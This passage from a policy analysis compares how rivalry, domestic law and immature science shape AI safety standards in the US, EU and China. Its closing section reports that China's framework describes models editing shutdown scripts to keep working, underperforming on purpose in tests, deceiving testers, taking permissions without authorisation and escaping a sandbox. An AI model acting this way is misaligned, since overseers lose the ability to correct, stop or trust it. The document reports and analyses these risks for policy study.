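Huawei's "New IP" failed much earlier in the process. In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese state-owned operators and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to study a replacement for the basic protocols that carry internet traffic, arguing that existing ones would not meet future needs such as guaranteed delivery times. Western governments objected, and critics feared that the design would give states more control over users. In March 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the current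 protocols, replied that it saw no need for a replacement. The ITU never adopted New IP, although similar ideas returned under other names.

Governments have votes at the ITU but none in the Internet Engineering Task Force, so the choice of venue mattered. Drezner calls choosing a venue for this kind of advantage forum-shopping. In Cato Unbound he gives an example in the opposite direction, where the United States and the EU created a separate body, ICANN, to manage internet names and addresses because the ITU was a problem for them. New IP's supporters could choose a friendlier organisation but couldn't make network operators want the product. This fits what participants in standards bodies told Kerry, that Chinese attempts to game the process had little success because the process mostly weeded out weak proposals.

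Some standards remain split. Marukawa, writing for the National Bureau of Asian Research, counted five digital television standards worldwide, with most governments supporting only one. Because a television in Japan does not have to communicate with one in Brazil, governments can keep their chosen standards indefinitely.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI safety procedures resemble television standards more than mobile networks. If a developer in Hangzhou tests a model against TC260's list of 31 risks and a developer in California uses a different set of questions, both models will still answer users. Because different procedures don't stop a product from working across borders, c may be well below 1.

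Split standards do cause some problems. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, which means connecting systems, from regulatory interoperability, which means overlap and consistency between rules. Poor regulatory interoperability leaves international companies unsure which standards to follow, and may let them shop around for the easiest rules. The number of documents adds to the confusion. One dataset cited in the paper lists more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards. A developer selling in both Europe and China may have to pay for two assessments, but that is a modest expense for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

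A larger harm could fall on people who never use either model. If one country tests thoroughly for help with biological weapons and another barely tests at all, terrorists can use the second country's models to attack the first. The danger comes from the difference in strictness, so two separate but equally strict tests would not create it. GCSP's July 2026 opinion piece *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* describes rival blocs that no longer share standards but increasingly worry about the same risks, including cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Comparing the texts of the three powers' requirements would show how far they overlap.

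Separate standards may even produce better tests for a while. Cabral and Salant modelled two companies that could each develop a technology or agree to share one. Sharing always raised profits in the short run, but both companies spent less on research because each one's improvements also helped its competitor. Under some conditions, the companies did best by staying separate until one made a breakthrough, then standardising on the better technology. Consumers could benefit too.

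Something similar could happen with tests for dangerous AI capabilities, which are still immature. If American and Chinese institutes try different methods, they may learn faster than a single committee that settles on a poor one. But the companies in the model compete to own the better technology, and governments have less to gain from owning a safety test, so they might underinvest in separate tests as well. Any benefit also depends on the rivals eventually comparing results, which telecoms companies had commercial reasons to do but security agencies may not.

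### Could the cost of separation rise?

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, make AI look more like telecoms because they need common protocols to use software tools and exchange messages with other agents. Two prominent protocols are the Model Context Protocol, released by the American company Anthropic in November 2024, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from April 2025. Chinese companies including Alibaba and Baidu adopted Anthropic's protocol in 2025, though they could have insisted on a domestic one. The attraction is the same as with GSM, since a tool built once for a common protocol works with many systems.

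A shared protocol discourages separate standards only for the safety features that agents need in order to communicate. It might specify how an agent proves its identity, shows that its user has authorised a payment, or responds to an instruction to stop. If American and Chinese agents handled these differently, transactions between them could fail. A test of whether a model helps people make nerve agents is not part of the protocol, and two agents can exchange messages without either having taken it. Agent protocols could therefore lead rivals to adopt common standards for identity and security while their tests for the gravest harms remain as separate as before.

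WAPI suggests that incompatibility may have limited effects even for features inside the protocol. Phone makers supported both security systems, and developers could do the same for agents or build gateways that translate between protocols. Rival governments may also block connections between their countries' agents on security grounds, in which case incompatibility would matter little.

Under a mutual recognition agreement for testing, an authority in one country accepts assessments carried out in another. The United States and the EU have had such an agreement for telecoms equipment since 1998. European laboratories can test products against American rules, and American laboratories can test them against European rules, so each side keeps its own rules and exporters avoid duplicate testing. Mutual recognition lowers c and makes separate standards easier to sustain.

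If countries recognise only results from a common test, the effect is the opposite, because a country with its own test loses the benefit of recognition and c rises. About 30 countries, including the United States and several EU members, accept one another's certificates up to certain levels under the Common Criteria, a method for evaluating the security of IT products. China has adopted the underlying ISO/IEC standard as a national standard but does not belong to the recognition arrangement, which shows that rivals can use the same standard without recognising each other's results.

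The incentive to join also depends on trade. American developers sell widely in Europe, so transatlantic recognition of assessments would save them substantial work. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so recognition there would spare them few assessments. Chinese developers have more to gain, because companies around the world download their openly released models, and buyers in Europe may want evidence that those models passed a test they recognise.

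## The view that competition brings standards sooner

Rival countries that don't want a shared standard may still hurry to write their own, because a country that dislikes its rival's standard has a reason to finish first. If so, competition could be good for safety. Few analysts have argued this outright for AI safety, so the case rests mostly on how committees work and how governments behave.

Committees usually find it easier to amend a draft than to start from nothing. Whoever supplies the draft chooses its terms, its structure and its scope, and in SC 42 widening the scope later takes a two-thirds vote. A government that expects a rival to propose a text therefore has a reason to propose one first. Trade law gives governments another reason to take part, since a country that stays out of the drafting may still have to base its own regulations on the resulting standard.

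Governments that care about the outcome may also pay for experts, and committees with more experts should work faster. For example, the French standards body was preparing training for current and future members of JTC 21 with money from an EU agency, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

### When it pays to be first

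The telecom model also shows when a race makes sense. In this model, a power gains 3 from its own design, 2 from its rival's, and 3 minus c if standards split. Suppose A publishes first and B then decides what to do.

If c is 1.5, B gains 2 by adopting A's text and only 1.5 by writing its own, so B adopts and A gains 3. If B had published first, B would have gained 3 and A 2. Either power therefore gains 1 more by being first, so both should hurry. If c is 0.4, B writes its own text whatever A does, so neither gains anything by being first.

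Since c is probably low for safety tests, the model predicts little racing over tests for frontier risk and more over agent protocols. But the powers could also race to get third countries to adopt their standards. A government with few AI experts may copy whichever text already exists, which gives the powers a reason to publish early even if they would never adopt each other's work.

### Start and publication dates

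| Document | Starting point | Publication | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI in an organisation | 2018 at the earliest, when SC 42 began work | 2023 | Five years or so at most |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Request for public input, July 2021 | January 2023 | 18 months |
| TC260's generative AI requirements | Public draft, October 2023 | Technical document, February 2024; national standard, April 2025 | 4 months; 18 months |
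| NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to its framework | Executive order, October 2023 | July 2024 | 9 months |
| TC260's labelling standard for AI-generated content | Public draft, September 2024 | March 2025 | 6 months |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models | Opening meeting, September 2024 | July 2025 | 9 months |
| TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Version 1.0, September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 months |
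| EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act | Commission's request, May 2023 | July 2026 | 38 months |
| The other standards in that request | Commission's request, May 2023 | Unfinished in October 2026 | At least 41 months |

Counting Europe's time from the Commission's request and China's from the public draft makes China look faster than it was. TC260's drafters worked on their texts before publishing a draft, and the dates don't show for how long. EN 18286 took about nine months from public draft to publication, half the time TC260's generative AI requirements took to become a national standard. Most of the European delay came earlier, in the 29 months between the Commission's request and the public draft.

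All the documents that took a year or less had a single authority in charge. TC260, NIST and the Commission consulted companies and outside experts, but national standards bodies could not delay the text with a vote. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 both needed agreement among national bodies. This difference explains the drafting times in the table better than each drafter's exposure to foreign competition does.

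### Why the European standards were late

The Commission originally wanted its AI Act standards by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first deadline was ambitious because it allowed only 23 months, while ISO and IEC now allow 36 months just to reach the approval stage. The Commission also made its request more than a year before the EU published the final law, so the drafters started without knowing exactly what their standards had to support.

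A presentation in a Council of the EU document gives three reasons for the difficulty: the subject was new and highly technical, consensus takes time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. According to ETUC, Commission officials told JTC 21's plenary in November 2025 that a shortage of technical expertise was largely to blame. The drafters of the risk management standard were then still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the text. Those working on the cybersecurity standard were rewriting their draft because the Commission had found that it did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard.

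Neither the United States nor China has a seat on JTC 21. The plenary had about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, plus observers from Japan and Canada. American companies can take part through their European offices, but neither the Commission nor the Council document attributes the delay to them.

In autumn 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their work on AI standards. On 30 September their technical boards stopped registering new AI projects outside the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes further measures from October. A small group of experienced experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well at public enquiry could skip the final vote. The aim was to have the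 standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

According to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, several members of JTC 21 objected that a smaller drafting group and fewer stages would weaken consensus. The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias.

EN 18286 was not one of the most delayed texts. It sets requirements for a quality management system, the procedures and records a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI. The draft went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025. Members still held a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. The standard was published by 30 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it "a significant milestone".

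The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Companies that follow it have since been presumed to comply with the AI Act's quality management duties. The other requested standards remained unfinished that month. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

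### The Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, while JTC 21 was meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The duties would start once standards and other support were ready, or by a fixed date at the latest.

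If the duties had started only once the standards were ready, a company that wanted to delay them could have had a reason to prolong discussion in the committee. The final law uses fixed dates instead. Member states and the Parliament reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would otherwise have begun.

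Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. The regulation attributes the delays to late standards and the late creation of national authorities. It also tells the Commission to make sure support for companies is in place in time, since the lack of it caused the postponement.

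Rivalry may have contributed to the postponement of the binding rules. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cites reports that big American and European technology firms had lobbied Brussels to ease the rules and that Washington had raised concerns. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, denied that the EU was backing down. The missing standards were a real obstacle and enough to explain a delay without lobbying. But the Commission had a limited power to write common specifications itself, and competitive pressure may have made postponement more attractive than using that power.

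### Rivalry, domestic law or new models

Domestic deadlines explain the timing of the faster documents well. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to produce its Generative AI Profile, and NIST published it on the last day. The AI Act called for the Code of Practice by 2 May 2025. It appeared on 10 July, about ten weeks late but shortly before the duties it supports began to apply on 2 August. China's rules on generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, and TC260 released its draft requirements about eight weeks later.

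OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year Washington, Brussels and Beijing were all working on rules for generative AI. The cluster of documents after that date might reflect a race, but it could also have appeared if each government had responded to ChatGPT without watching the others.

China's safety framework fits this view less clearly. Its first version was meant to support Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative, and TC260 published both versions with official English translations. But in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) judge that the framework is mainly for Chinese ministries, companies and standards bodies. TC260 released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. Sheehan and Singer link the new material in version 2.0 to developments such as the spread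 of open-source models and the arrival of reasoning models.

Sheehan and Singer also expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States, citing TC260's record. TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards four months after the first framework, and called for organisations to help draft a risk-grading standard ten days after the second. Sheehan and Singer don't attribute this speed to foreign competition.

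Rivalry could still affect timing indirectly, by encouraging governments to pass the laws that set these deadlines. The American statute that ordered NIST's risk framework lists continued US leadership in AI among its purposes, and the AI Act's preamble says the EU should be a global leader in trustworthy AI. But governments say such things about many laws, and neither statement shows that a rival's standard changed a deadline.

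### Do committees with rivals work faster?

*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists 44 published standards and 48 in development in July 2026 for SC 42, which includes the rival powers. The European JTC 21 had 18 published and 35 in development. SC 42 has therefore published a little over five standards a year since 2018, and JTC 21 between three and four a year since 2021. The gap is too small to attribute to rivalry, because SC 42 is older and has more members, and JTC 21's total can include texts it adopted from ISO and IEC.

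SC 42 leads the work on a standard for logging, which means recording events in an AI system. The enquiry on that standard closed on 10 February 2026, 19 days after the enquiry on EN 18286. EN 18286 was finished first, and the logging standard was still in development in July. SC 42's Alibaba-led guidance on generative AI risks was also unfinished, 21 months after its proposal. A race between the powers should be easiest to see in that project, because Chinese experts supplied the first draft and all the powers care about the subject.

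Competition seems to produce new institutions faster than it produces standards. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). That same month, a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. In June, a US executive order had set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release, but the order does not directly mention testing.

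### Whether faster documents require more

The documents that were written faster fall at different levels of the five-level scale. TC260's February 2024 technical document, published four months after the public draft, set a pass mark for generated content. NIST's profile took nine months and gets no higher than "named" because its suggestions are voluntary. The Code of Practice took about as long and reaches "process required" for the companies that sign it. Documents written quickly can therefore still be demanding, at least when one authority controls the text.

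JTC 21 finished the easier kind of standard first. EN 18286 requires processes, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. Drafts that need agreed measurements, such as those on bias, datasets and computer vision, were still unfinished in July 2026. More experts or an earlier start might have helped, but a political deadline doesn't help a committee decide how much bias is too much or how to measure it reliably.

According to ETUC, the working group on risk management also set aside contributions for a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish the main standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. By July, JTC 21's programme included a checklist of AI risks, which may be the same project. The committee plans to publish it as a technical report, so it will contain no requirements. Under the October 2025 measures, if a draft skips the final vote, the committee also leaves comments from the public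 enquiry for the next version, so a stricter test proposed on time could still be left out of the published standard.

Europe's rush to write standards did little to address frontier risk. EN 18286 covers high-risk systems, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Developers of these models can use the Code of Practice to show compliance, but it gives them no presumption of conformity.

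## The view that rivalry is not the main cause

Domestic laws and drafting procedures explain the timing of recent AI standards better than rivalry does, and other causes may explain their contents too. A committee cannot specify a test that scientists have not developed. Companies supply many of the experts and have little reason to write rules that could stop them selling a product. The EU, the US and China may also mean different things by safety, for reasons that predate their rivalry over AI. If these causes are strong enough, safety clauses would be sparse or mismatched even without rivalry.

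### The science may not be ready

Mature safety standards in older industries set numerical pass marks. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), US aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable.

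Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. For example, a company might promise to add safeguards once a model can give a novice real help with a known biological weapon. This threshold measures what the model can do rather than the likelihood of deaths, which also depends on how many people want such a weapon and what else they would need to make one.

Many developers also measure marginal risk, the extra risk that a model adds to some baseline, but they use different baselines. Suppose an attacker succeeds 2 percent of the time without AI, 6 percent with a company's last model and 8 percent with its new one. The new model adds six percentage points compared with no AI, but two compared with the last model. A standard that allowed an increase of three points would ban the model under the first baseline and permit it under the second. If companies could always compare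 a model with its predecessor, five releases that each added two points could raise the success rate by ten points without any of them breaking the limit. Ziosi and colleagues report that some researchers call this a "boiling frog" problem.

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) sorted topics by how ready they were for standards. It put testing methods and metrics in the "ready" group, though it said some subtopics needed more study. Datasets for testing needed more scientific work, and techniques for explaining how a model reaches its outputs needed much more. A clause that specifies a test needs both a method and a dataset, such as the 400 questions in the invented clause on weapons. NIST warned that a standard written ahead of the science could be "technically incoherent". Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) reissued the plan under the Trump administration with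 only minor editorial changes.

Expert interviews also support this view. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), Roberts and Ziosi spoke to 50 experts from standards bodies, competing consortia, governments and companies. The interviewees described four obstacles: low adoption, uneven participation, disputes over values, and the speed and complexity of the technology. Rivalry was not among the four, though it could worsen several of them. Roberts and Ziosi concluded that formal bodies should handle well-established problems and leave detailed technical specifications to newer, faster institutions. They used bias in language models as their example, and it may not be a good guide to weapons tests, which involve more secrecy.

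JTC 21's slow progress on drafts that need agreed measurements also fits this explanation, since neither the United States nor China has a seat there.

Immature science can explain why standards lack tests and pass marks, but not why they lack duties. A committee can require developers to assess whether a model helps with weapons, and to keep a record, before anyone has agreed on a test. Ziosi and colleagues' own classification supports this distinction. Of the seven open problems they list in setting the scope and objectives of risk management, they classify four as failures to put agreed practice into effect, three as clashes with established risk management, and none as a lack of scientific consensus. Measurement matters more at later stages, so those may look different.

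### What companies want from a standard

Roberts and Ziosi explain why companies need more of a push to write safety standards than connection standards. Companies agree on how to connect their products because this helps all of them sell. A safety standard mostly protects other people, so companies usually need a law, a threat to their reputation or a demanding customer before they adopt one. In some industries a dominant buyer requires its suppliers to be certified, but AI models are used in so many sectors that few buyers have that much influence.

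When companies do accept a safety standard, they have good reason to prefer one about process. A developer that already has a review committee can describe it and claim to comply. A shared test would let customers compare the developer's results with a competitor's, and a pass mark could force the developer to hold back an expensive model.

The companies' public position is consistent with this. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, wrote to NIST in 2024 that voluntary standards give organisations flexibility as the technology changes. It also supported doing the scientific work before writing standards. The argument that the science is not ready may be true and still suit the companies that make it.

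A flexible standard can still be strict, though. NIST's plan describes performance-based standards as flexible because they focus on outcomes. A pass mark for a model's answers about nerve agents, for example, would let a company filter its training data, block certain requests or use any other method that worked. A company that only wanted to choose its own methods could accept such a clause, and one with unusually good safeguards might welcome it because its competitors could fail.

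The claim that companies supply most of the experts is plausible but hard to check. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposes and drafts standards. TC260's generative AI standard, which does name its drafters, contains a pass mark even though AI companies helped write it. Company involvement therefore does not guarantee a weak standard, at least when the state sets the agenda.

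### Three meanings of safety

The EU began building its system of product standards and conformity checks in the 1980s, for goods such as toys and machinery. The Chinese word *anquan* also carried its political meaning long before anyone applied it to chatbots. In the preprint *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to measure such differences in official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

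Their software merged fixed expressions such as "high risk" into single terms, then moved a window 15 terms wide along each text. It linked two terms mainly when they shared windows more often than chance would predict, using this score, where P is the share of windows that contain the terms:

score = log₂[P(x and y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x and y)

A score of 0 means two terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together. In the EU texts, "safety" appears in 1,626 windows, "health" in 975 and both in 715. That is about 3.4 times the chance rate and gives a score of 0.52. Guo and Zhang also counted each term's links and measured which terms connect to other well-connected terms.

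| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* |
| Terms tied to other well-connected terms | Conformity assessment, notified body (an independent certifier), quality management | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Closest terms to "safety" or *anquan* | Health, security | Robustness, reliability | Stability, evaluation |
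| Guo and Zhang's interpretation | A product to certify | A system to optimise | Infrastructure to keep stable |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words while regulating different things, which they call "structural incommensurability". On this view, governments could sincerely want common rules and still fail to write them, even without rivalry.

Guo and Zhang's evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests, especially for the United States. They do not list their documents or say how many they used. Their published scores imply about 2,000 overlapping 15-term windows of US text, compared with about 6,200 for China and 7,400 for the EU. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in 15 US windows, the number a single mention would produce. The finding that Americans treat safety as an engineering property may therefore rest on one mention of each word. "Finance"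 is among the three best-connected US terms despite appearing only six times.

Some of the differences may also come from the type of document. A product law will mention certifiers more often than an executive order will, whichever country writes it. The EU texts also cover more than certified products. "General-purpose AI" appears in them 216 times and "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, 132 times.

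Guo and Zhang say the differences come from older institutions. A more basic problem with this argument is that all their texts date from years when the powers were already competing, so the texts cannot show whether the differences or the rivalry came first. Governments with different general ideas of safety might also define a specific danger, such as a model that helps someone make a nerve agent, in exactly the same way.

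### Agreement in international organisations

*Beyond the AI arms race* (2026) is an opinion piece by the research lead of a project at the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. It reports that the project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found convergence where the researchers had expected fragmentation. However, it names only eight bodies, and the two underlying studies also cover eight.

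For *Moving beyond competition* (2024), Turobov, Coyle and Harding collected 714 documents from 2016 to March 2024: 363 from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the WTO and 63 from the UN. For *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), Turobov and colleagues added 327 documents from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, 72 from the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and 71 from the G20. In both studies, the researchers used a language model to help identify themes, then reviewed the themes by hand and mapped them.

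All four bodies in the 2025 study shared ten themes, including education, work, gender equality and climate policy. Turobov and colleagues argue that the bodies pursue the same ends by different means, which they call functional equivalence. To reduce bias, for example, APEC favours supervised trials of new systems, while the G20 wants more varied training data. The opinion piece attributes this convergence to shared problems and predicts that it will outlast diplomatic quarrels. Researchers at George Mason University saw a similar pattern in national AI strategies. Spain's approach had much in common with those of Latin American governments.

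These studies provide little evidence about safety standards. The sample includes no standards body, and frontier risk is not one of the ten shared themes. "AI risks" was among the 15 most common themes only for the African Union and the G20. A theme shows only that a document mentions a subject. Turobov and colleagues treat trials and varied data as leading to the same outcome, but they do not measure outcomes.

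Dilution would also produce agreement on broad themes. If members of the G20 or APEC removed everything that any one of them disliked, subjects such as education and climate policy would remain. Counting shared themes therefore cannot show whether the members agreed at the outset.

### How rivalry could work through the other causes

People who blame rivalry can reply that it makes the other causes worse. Test methods mature when different laboratories run them and compare results. If American and Chinese institutes keep their weapons tests from each other, the science will mature more slowly, and committees will truthfully report that they have little to standardise. Choosing which countries' institutes work together is a diplomatic decision as well as a scientific one. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups in which government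 institutes could work on standards. The first consists of countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, which China did not sign, the second adds China, and the third is open to all.

Rivalry can also strengthen companies' influence. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) quotes a policy paper in which OpenAI called for other nations to recognise standards "on behalf of the US private sector". A government that sees its AI companies as national assets has a reason to help them get the standards they prefer. Rivalry may also affect what officials mean by safety, since those who fear a foreign power are more likely to treat AI as a matter of national security.

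This reply is easy to stretch to fit any result. Some secrecy about weapons tests would remain without rivalry, and the American preference for private, voluntary standards is older than the contest over AI. Anyone arguing that rivalry matters needs evidence that it adds something to what these causes would produce anyway.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

One approach is to compare fields by how mature their measurements are and how strongly the great powers compete over them.

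| | Strong competition | Little competition |
|---|---|---|
| Mature measurement | Security of IT products | Safety of medical devices |
| Immature measurement | AI help with biological weapons | Energy use of AI models |

If immaturity is the main cause, standards should be thin in immature fields and detailed in mature ones, whatever the level of rivalry. If rivalry is the main cause, standards should be thinner in fields with strong rivalry than in equally mature fields with less. In IT security, a mature field where the great powers now compete, competition seems to have limited trust in Common Criteria test results more than it limited the standard's text, which China adopted. But the standard dates from the 1990s, before the present rivalry.

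Bias in AI is another possible comparison because it has little military value. Roberts and Ziosi note that a 2024 ISO/IEC document covers ways to measure and treat bias but does not focus on language models. This fits the immaturity explanation, but bias is an imperfect test because governments also disagree about what is fair.

The material that allied governments share with each other would be better evidence. If the United States and its partners exchange detailed test methods among themselves but offer only general duties in SC 42, rivalry is probably keeping detail out of the international text. If their joint documents are just as vague, immature science is a better explanation. But if a committee keeps rejecting a test after independent laboratories have confirmed that it works, immature science no longer explains the rejection.

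Researchers could distinguish corporate interests from national ones by looking at who objects to a proposed pass mark. Opposition from American, Chinese and European companies alike would suggest a commercial motive, while a split along national lines would suggest rivalry. Different concepts of safety should matter most for subjects such as political speech and least for nerve agents, which all three governments regard as dangerous.

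## What China's safety framework and national standards require

No foreign government has a vote in TC260, so its documents show what China requires when it doesn't have to bargain with rivals. If rivalry dilutes international texts, TC260's documents should be stronger than those texts. They are strict about political content but much weaker on frontier risk.

### From policy to standard

Chinese AI standards usually follow a broadly worded rule from a ministry or the Cyberspace Administration of China. The 2023 measures on generative AI, for example, ban content that incites people to overthrow the state but don't specify how a company should check its model. TC260 then supplies the definitions, sample sizes and pass marks.

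TC260 can issue several kinds of document, which differ in legal force. Its secretariat publishes non-binding practice guides on current topics. *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to securing AI applications, lists two of China's largest banks, Huawei, Alibaba, Xiaomi and the data centres of several ministries among its drafters. Technical documents such as TC260-003, the February 2024 version of the generative AI requirements, also have no formal legal force, but officials can expect companies to meet them when registering a service. National standards numbered GB, rather than GB/T, are mandatory.

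China's work on AI agents has moved from policy towards a mandatory standard. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy that Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes as the first to treat agents as a subject of governance in their own right. The policy identifies "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). By late July the Standardization Administration had approved a plan for a mandatory standard on the safety of agent applications, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from the state research centre 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. TC260 also has a new working group on AI safety and has published a 90-page report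 on agents, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* in the newsletter AI Safety in China.

In January 2025, TC260 drafted an AI Safety Standards System, a list of existing and future standards that would put its safety framework into effect. AI Safety in China noted early that year that national plans for AI standards explicitly mentioned frontier risks. A year later, according to AI Safety in China, TC260 had yet to update the list.

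### The first two versions of the framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework lists risks and pairs each with countermeasures. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), version 1.0, divides the risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use. Version 2.0 adds a third group, for wider effects on society and the environment, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three groups to version 1.0, but version 1.0's text has only two.

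The table compares versions 1.0 and 2.0 on the subjects closest to frontier risk. The entries for 1.0 come from TC260's own text, and those for 2.0 come from accounts by SESEC and by Sheehan and Singer.

| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Terrorists could get weapons knowledge from models that look up documents while answering |
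| Countermeasures | Keep sensitive weapons data out of training, limit services to their intended use, trace who uses them and for what | Include keeping sensitive weapons data out of training |
| Loss of control | AI could acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans | Heads a new list of principles, with humans keeping the final decision |
| Countermeasures | Emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors | Include circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations |
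| Open-weight models | Encourages open-source release; notes that flaws in a base model can pass to models built on it | Adds that criminals could more easily train malicious models |
| Countermeasures | General protection against tampering | Better assessment of how flaws spread |
| Risk grades | Proposes grading, without defining grades | Five grades: low, moderate, considerable, major, extremely serious |

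Version 1.0 of the framework already named weapons misuse as a risk, although Sheehan and Singer count it among those that 2.0 newly covers. Its instruction to exclude weapons data from training is nearly identical to the one they quote from 2.0. Version 2.0 adds an explanation of how the knowledge could leak, which shows a limit of the old countermeasure: a developer can remove every weapons document from the training data and still release a model that finds one through a search tool.

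Version 1.0 of the framework had a larger gap in its countermeasure for loss of control. TC260 described an AI system that seizes power from humans, but responded with emergency controls for particular sectors, and a powerful model in a company's own laboratory belongs to none of those sectors. The circuit breakers in version 2.0 fit the danger better, but they help only if the system can't disable them, and developers don't have to follow the framework.

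Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 of the framework as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This matters because Chinese companies release so many of these models. However, they call the proposed countermeasure "unsatisfying". Competition may explain why it isn't stricter, since Chinese companies win users abroad through open release and a strict rule would hurt them more than their American rivals. But a strong countermeasure would be hard to write in any country, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

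The five grades depend on how intelligent a system is, what it is for and how widely people use it. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme rather general, and its drafters left sector regulators to adapt it. The three factors suit finished products better than frontier models. An official could grade a hospital's diagnostic system because its purpose and number of patients are known. A company that publishes a model's weights does not know what people will use the model for or how many will use it, so it could judge only the model's intelligence in advance.

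### Version 3.0

TC260 released a third version of the framework on 14 September 2026, again during the annual cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted the text with research institutes and companies under the internet regulator's guidance, and kept the same structure of risks, technical countermeasures and governance measures.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes its largest change on frontier risk by listing loss of control among models' present weaknesses, no longer only as a distant possibility. It warns that models may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive the people testing them, hide their abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed section describes industry reports of models that edited shutdown scripts to keep working, did worse on purpose when they detected a test, and broke out of an isolated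 environment into real outside systems to raise a test score. TC260 names no company, but the last case matches the July 2026 intrusion in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The preface also discusses recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up its own development, and whether its pace could exceed human control.

Version 3.0 is also more specific about open models. Users may remove or bypass the models' safety mechanisms, and a developer cannot fix every copy at once. TC260 also criticises closed models because outsiders struggle to audit their rules. An American company would probably accept the criticism of open models more readily than that of closed ones, and a Chinese company the reverse.

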